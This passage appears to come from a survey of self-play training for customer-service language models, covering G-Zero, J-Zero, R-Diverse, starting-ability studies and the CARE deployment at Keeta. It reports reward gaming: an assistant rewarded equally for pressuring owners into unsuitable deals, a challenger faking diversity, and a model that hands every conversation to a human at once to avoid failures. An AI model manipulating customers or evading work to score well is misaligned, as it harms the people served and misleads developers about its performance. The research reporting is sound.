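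GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded in 44.2% of calls. However, the test calls, like the training calls, went to simulated owners, so the trained assistant had practised with them and GPT-4o had not. Suh and colleagues found that gains with a training partner may not carry over to people, and Dai and colleagues report no test with real restaurant owners. The reward also counts every agreement equally, so an assistant gets the same reward for pressuring an owner into an unsuitable promotion as for offering a good deal.

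### Replacing or retraining the judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to train on open-ended requests without any judge. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a short hint. A second model, the generator, answers the request without seeing the hint. The program then measures how much the hint would have changed the generator's mind:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log *p*(token without hint) − log *p*(token with hint)]

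If the hint halves the probability of every token in the original answer, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive requests. The generator then answers each request with and without the hint, and preference tuning trains it to favour the answer written with the hint. The researchers discard the half of the pairs with the largest δ, partly because they suspect those hints often reveal the answer.

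δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, but not whether the new answer is better. For a request about descaling a kettle, a hint to assume the user means a kettledrum makes the original answer very unlikely, so δ is large. Discarding pairs with extreme values of δ removes some bad hints, but there is no check on whether the remaining hints helped.

The gains were small. After two rounds, the average score rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. Four of the seven scores in that average come from a single instruction-following test. On open-ended chat, the Llama model improved from 24.1% to 27.9%, while the Qwen model fell from 8.9% to 8.5%.

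*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps a judge but retrains it along with the challenger and solver. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its errors, so *J-Zero* uses pairs of answers whose ranking can be assumed from how the models produced them. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, the challenger splits a task into parts and combines the solver's answers to them, and the combined answer ranks above the solver's direct answer to the whole task.

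*J-Zero* raised a 4-billion-parameter solver's average score on open-ended tasks from 9.6 to 20.8 over ten rounds. With a frozen judge, the solver improved almost as fast for three rounds, then levelled off and finished at 16.4. Retraining the judge therefore let the solver improve further, although the frozen judge was enough for about 60% of the gain. That judge was a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the solver. *G-Zero*, which has no judge, reached only 10.9 in the same comparison, so part of *J-Zero*'s advantage probably comes from preferences its judge had already learned.

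### New tasks that only look different

A challenger can also appear to produce variety while repeating itself. Li, He and colleagues (2026) call this "Diversity Illusion" in *R-Diverse*. They studied R-Zero, an earlier method that rewards a challenger for mathematical problems that the solver answers inconsistently and penalises problems that share wording with others in the same batch. The penalty fell during training, but the problems required increasingly similar skills, both within a round and compared with earlier rounds.

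A puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits by their legs needs the same method as one about vehicles and wheels. Li and colleagues had a coding model translate each problem into a short program with the names removed, then compared the programs. They also penalised new problems that resembled those from any earlier round, and mixed some old problems back into training. A 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 52.6 over five rounds. R-Zero reached 49.1 and typically levelled off or declined after three rounds.

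No program captures what a service conversation requires. The nearest equivalent may be the conversation's sequence of moves. If conversations were compared by that sequence, a challenger would get no credit for changing only the product, such as replacing kettles with toasters.

### How capable the starting model must be

These loops improve a model that can already do part of the task. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applied one self-training method to three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, using logic puzzles about groups of people. The 1-billion-parameter model hardly improved, from 7.8% to 8.4% correct. The 4-billion model's accuracy rose by 31.2% relative to its starting level, and the 12-billion model came close to the 27-billion model without self-training. The study estimates that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy, because below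 that the errors in its own feedback outweigh the useful signal. This estimate is rough even for these puzzles, since it rests on only three trained models.

*J-Zero* shows a similar effect within one training run. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an independent judge, preferred the answer assembled from parts in only 21.1% of comparisons, excluding ties, so most of those training labels were probably wrong. The solver could not yet answer the parts reliably, and combining them made the answer worse. From the fourth round the assembled answers won more than half the time, and later about 70–80%. The other kind of pair was reliable at the start, at 87.9%, which may have offset the wrong labels while the judge was being trained in the early rounds.

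Self-play can stall even when the starting model is capable. *π-Play* (2026) trained three models of 4 billion or 8 billion parameters on search tasks, and gains became marginal or stopped after the second round. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers one reason. A model trained with *Absolute Zero*'s method solved more problems than its starting model when each had a few attempts, but the starting model did better with many attempts, though not by a statistically significant margin. Self-play had mainly made good answers more frequent. The study argues that such training can't produce a solution that has zero probability under the starting model.

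A model can learn from scratch when the data is simpler than conversation. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) starts with random parameters. One model writes programs, a computer runs them to produce sequences of bytes, and a second model learns to predict the sequences. The second model also got better at predicting natural data, although it had never trained on any. Such a model can learn general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but it can't discover that "refund" means returning money, because that is a convention among English speakers.

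None of these experiments varied the starting model in conversations with a simulated user, so the minimum starting ability for dialogue is unknown. It may be higher than for puzzles, since one model has to play a believable customer as well as a competent assistant.

### When real conversations arrive

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research in which self-play collapses unless developers control what enters training and tie the reward to something outside the model. Once an assistant has users, real conversations can help developers do both.

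Some developers of new products already have related conversations. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer for financial sales calls, built partly to help launch assistants that have no data of their own. The simulated customer was itself trained on 72,296 real calls, selected from about 242,000. An established lender could use this approach for a new product, but a new company would have no calls to train the customer on.

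*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the period after launch at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. GPT-5.4 was already answering customers, and the company wanted to replace it with its own 31-billion-parameter model. The researchers fine-tuned the first version on screened logs of GPT-5.4 serving real customers. It passed 93.0% of simulated test cases, up from 79.0%, but the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure also rose, from 5.59% to 6.42%. The model had learned the usual procedure but not how to avoid mistakes arising from its own decisions.

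The model then improved through a repeated process:

1. It serves some of the customers while GPT-5.4 serves the rest.
2. An outside frontier model inspects its conversations for failures, and independent reviews confirm them.
3. If a tool or written procedure caused the failure, engineers repair it. If the model did, a program cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and the frontier model writes a correction, which is then verified against the policy.
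4. A copy of the model receives the diagnosis and correction and acts as a teacher. The student writes its own decision without seeing either, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The new version must pass simulated tests, a comparison with GPT-5.4 on real customers and a human review.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Simulated conversations with a failure | Real customers' satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
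|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from logs | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| Update 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| Update 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| Update 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| Update 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| Update 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

The last two differences in satisfaction are not statistically significant, so the model matched GPT-5.4 rather than overtaking it. Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, which may explain some of the trend. The satisfaction comparison is more reliable because those changes applied to both models at the same time.

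The model's behavior depended on how it was trained on corrections, of which the last update used only 280. When Jiang and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead, the model began producing tool calls without stopping. With preference tuning, it began handing conversations to a human in the first turn and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Its failure rate was just 1.88%, because the model has few chances to make a mistake in a conversation that ends immediately.

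In this process the model learns from its own conversations, but real customers write the other side, which should reduce the risk of model collapse. The process also depends on an outside frontier model and on people who repair tools and approve releases. Keeta already had a working assistant and its logs, so *CARE* doesn't test whether self-play could have prepared a model for its first customers.

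Generated conversations remain useful as tests after launch. Whenever Keeta changes a policy, no customer has yet talked to the assistant under the new rules, so a small cold-start problem returns. A program writes new simulated cases from the latest policy. The simulated customer knows only what a real one would have seen, and can deny receiving an order only after learning that the system lists it as delivered. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely these customers resemble Keeta's real ones.
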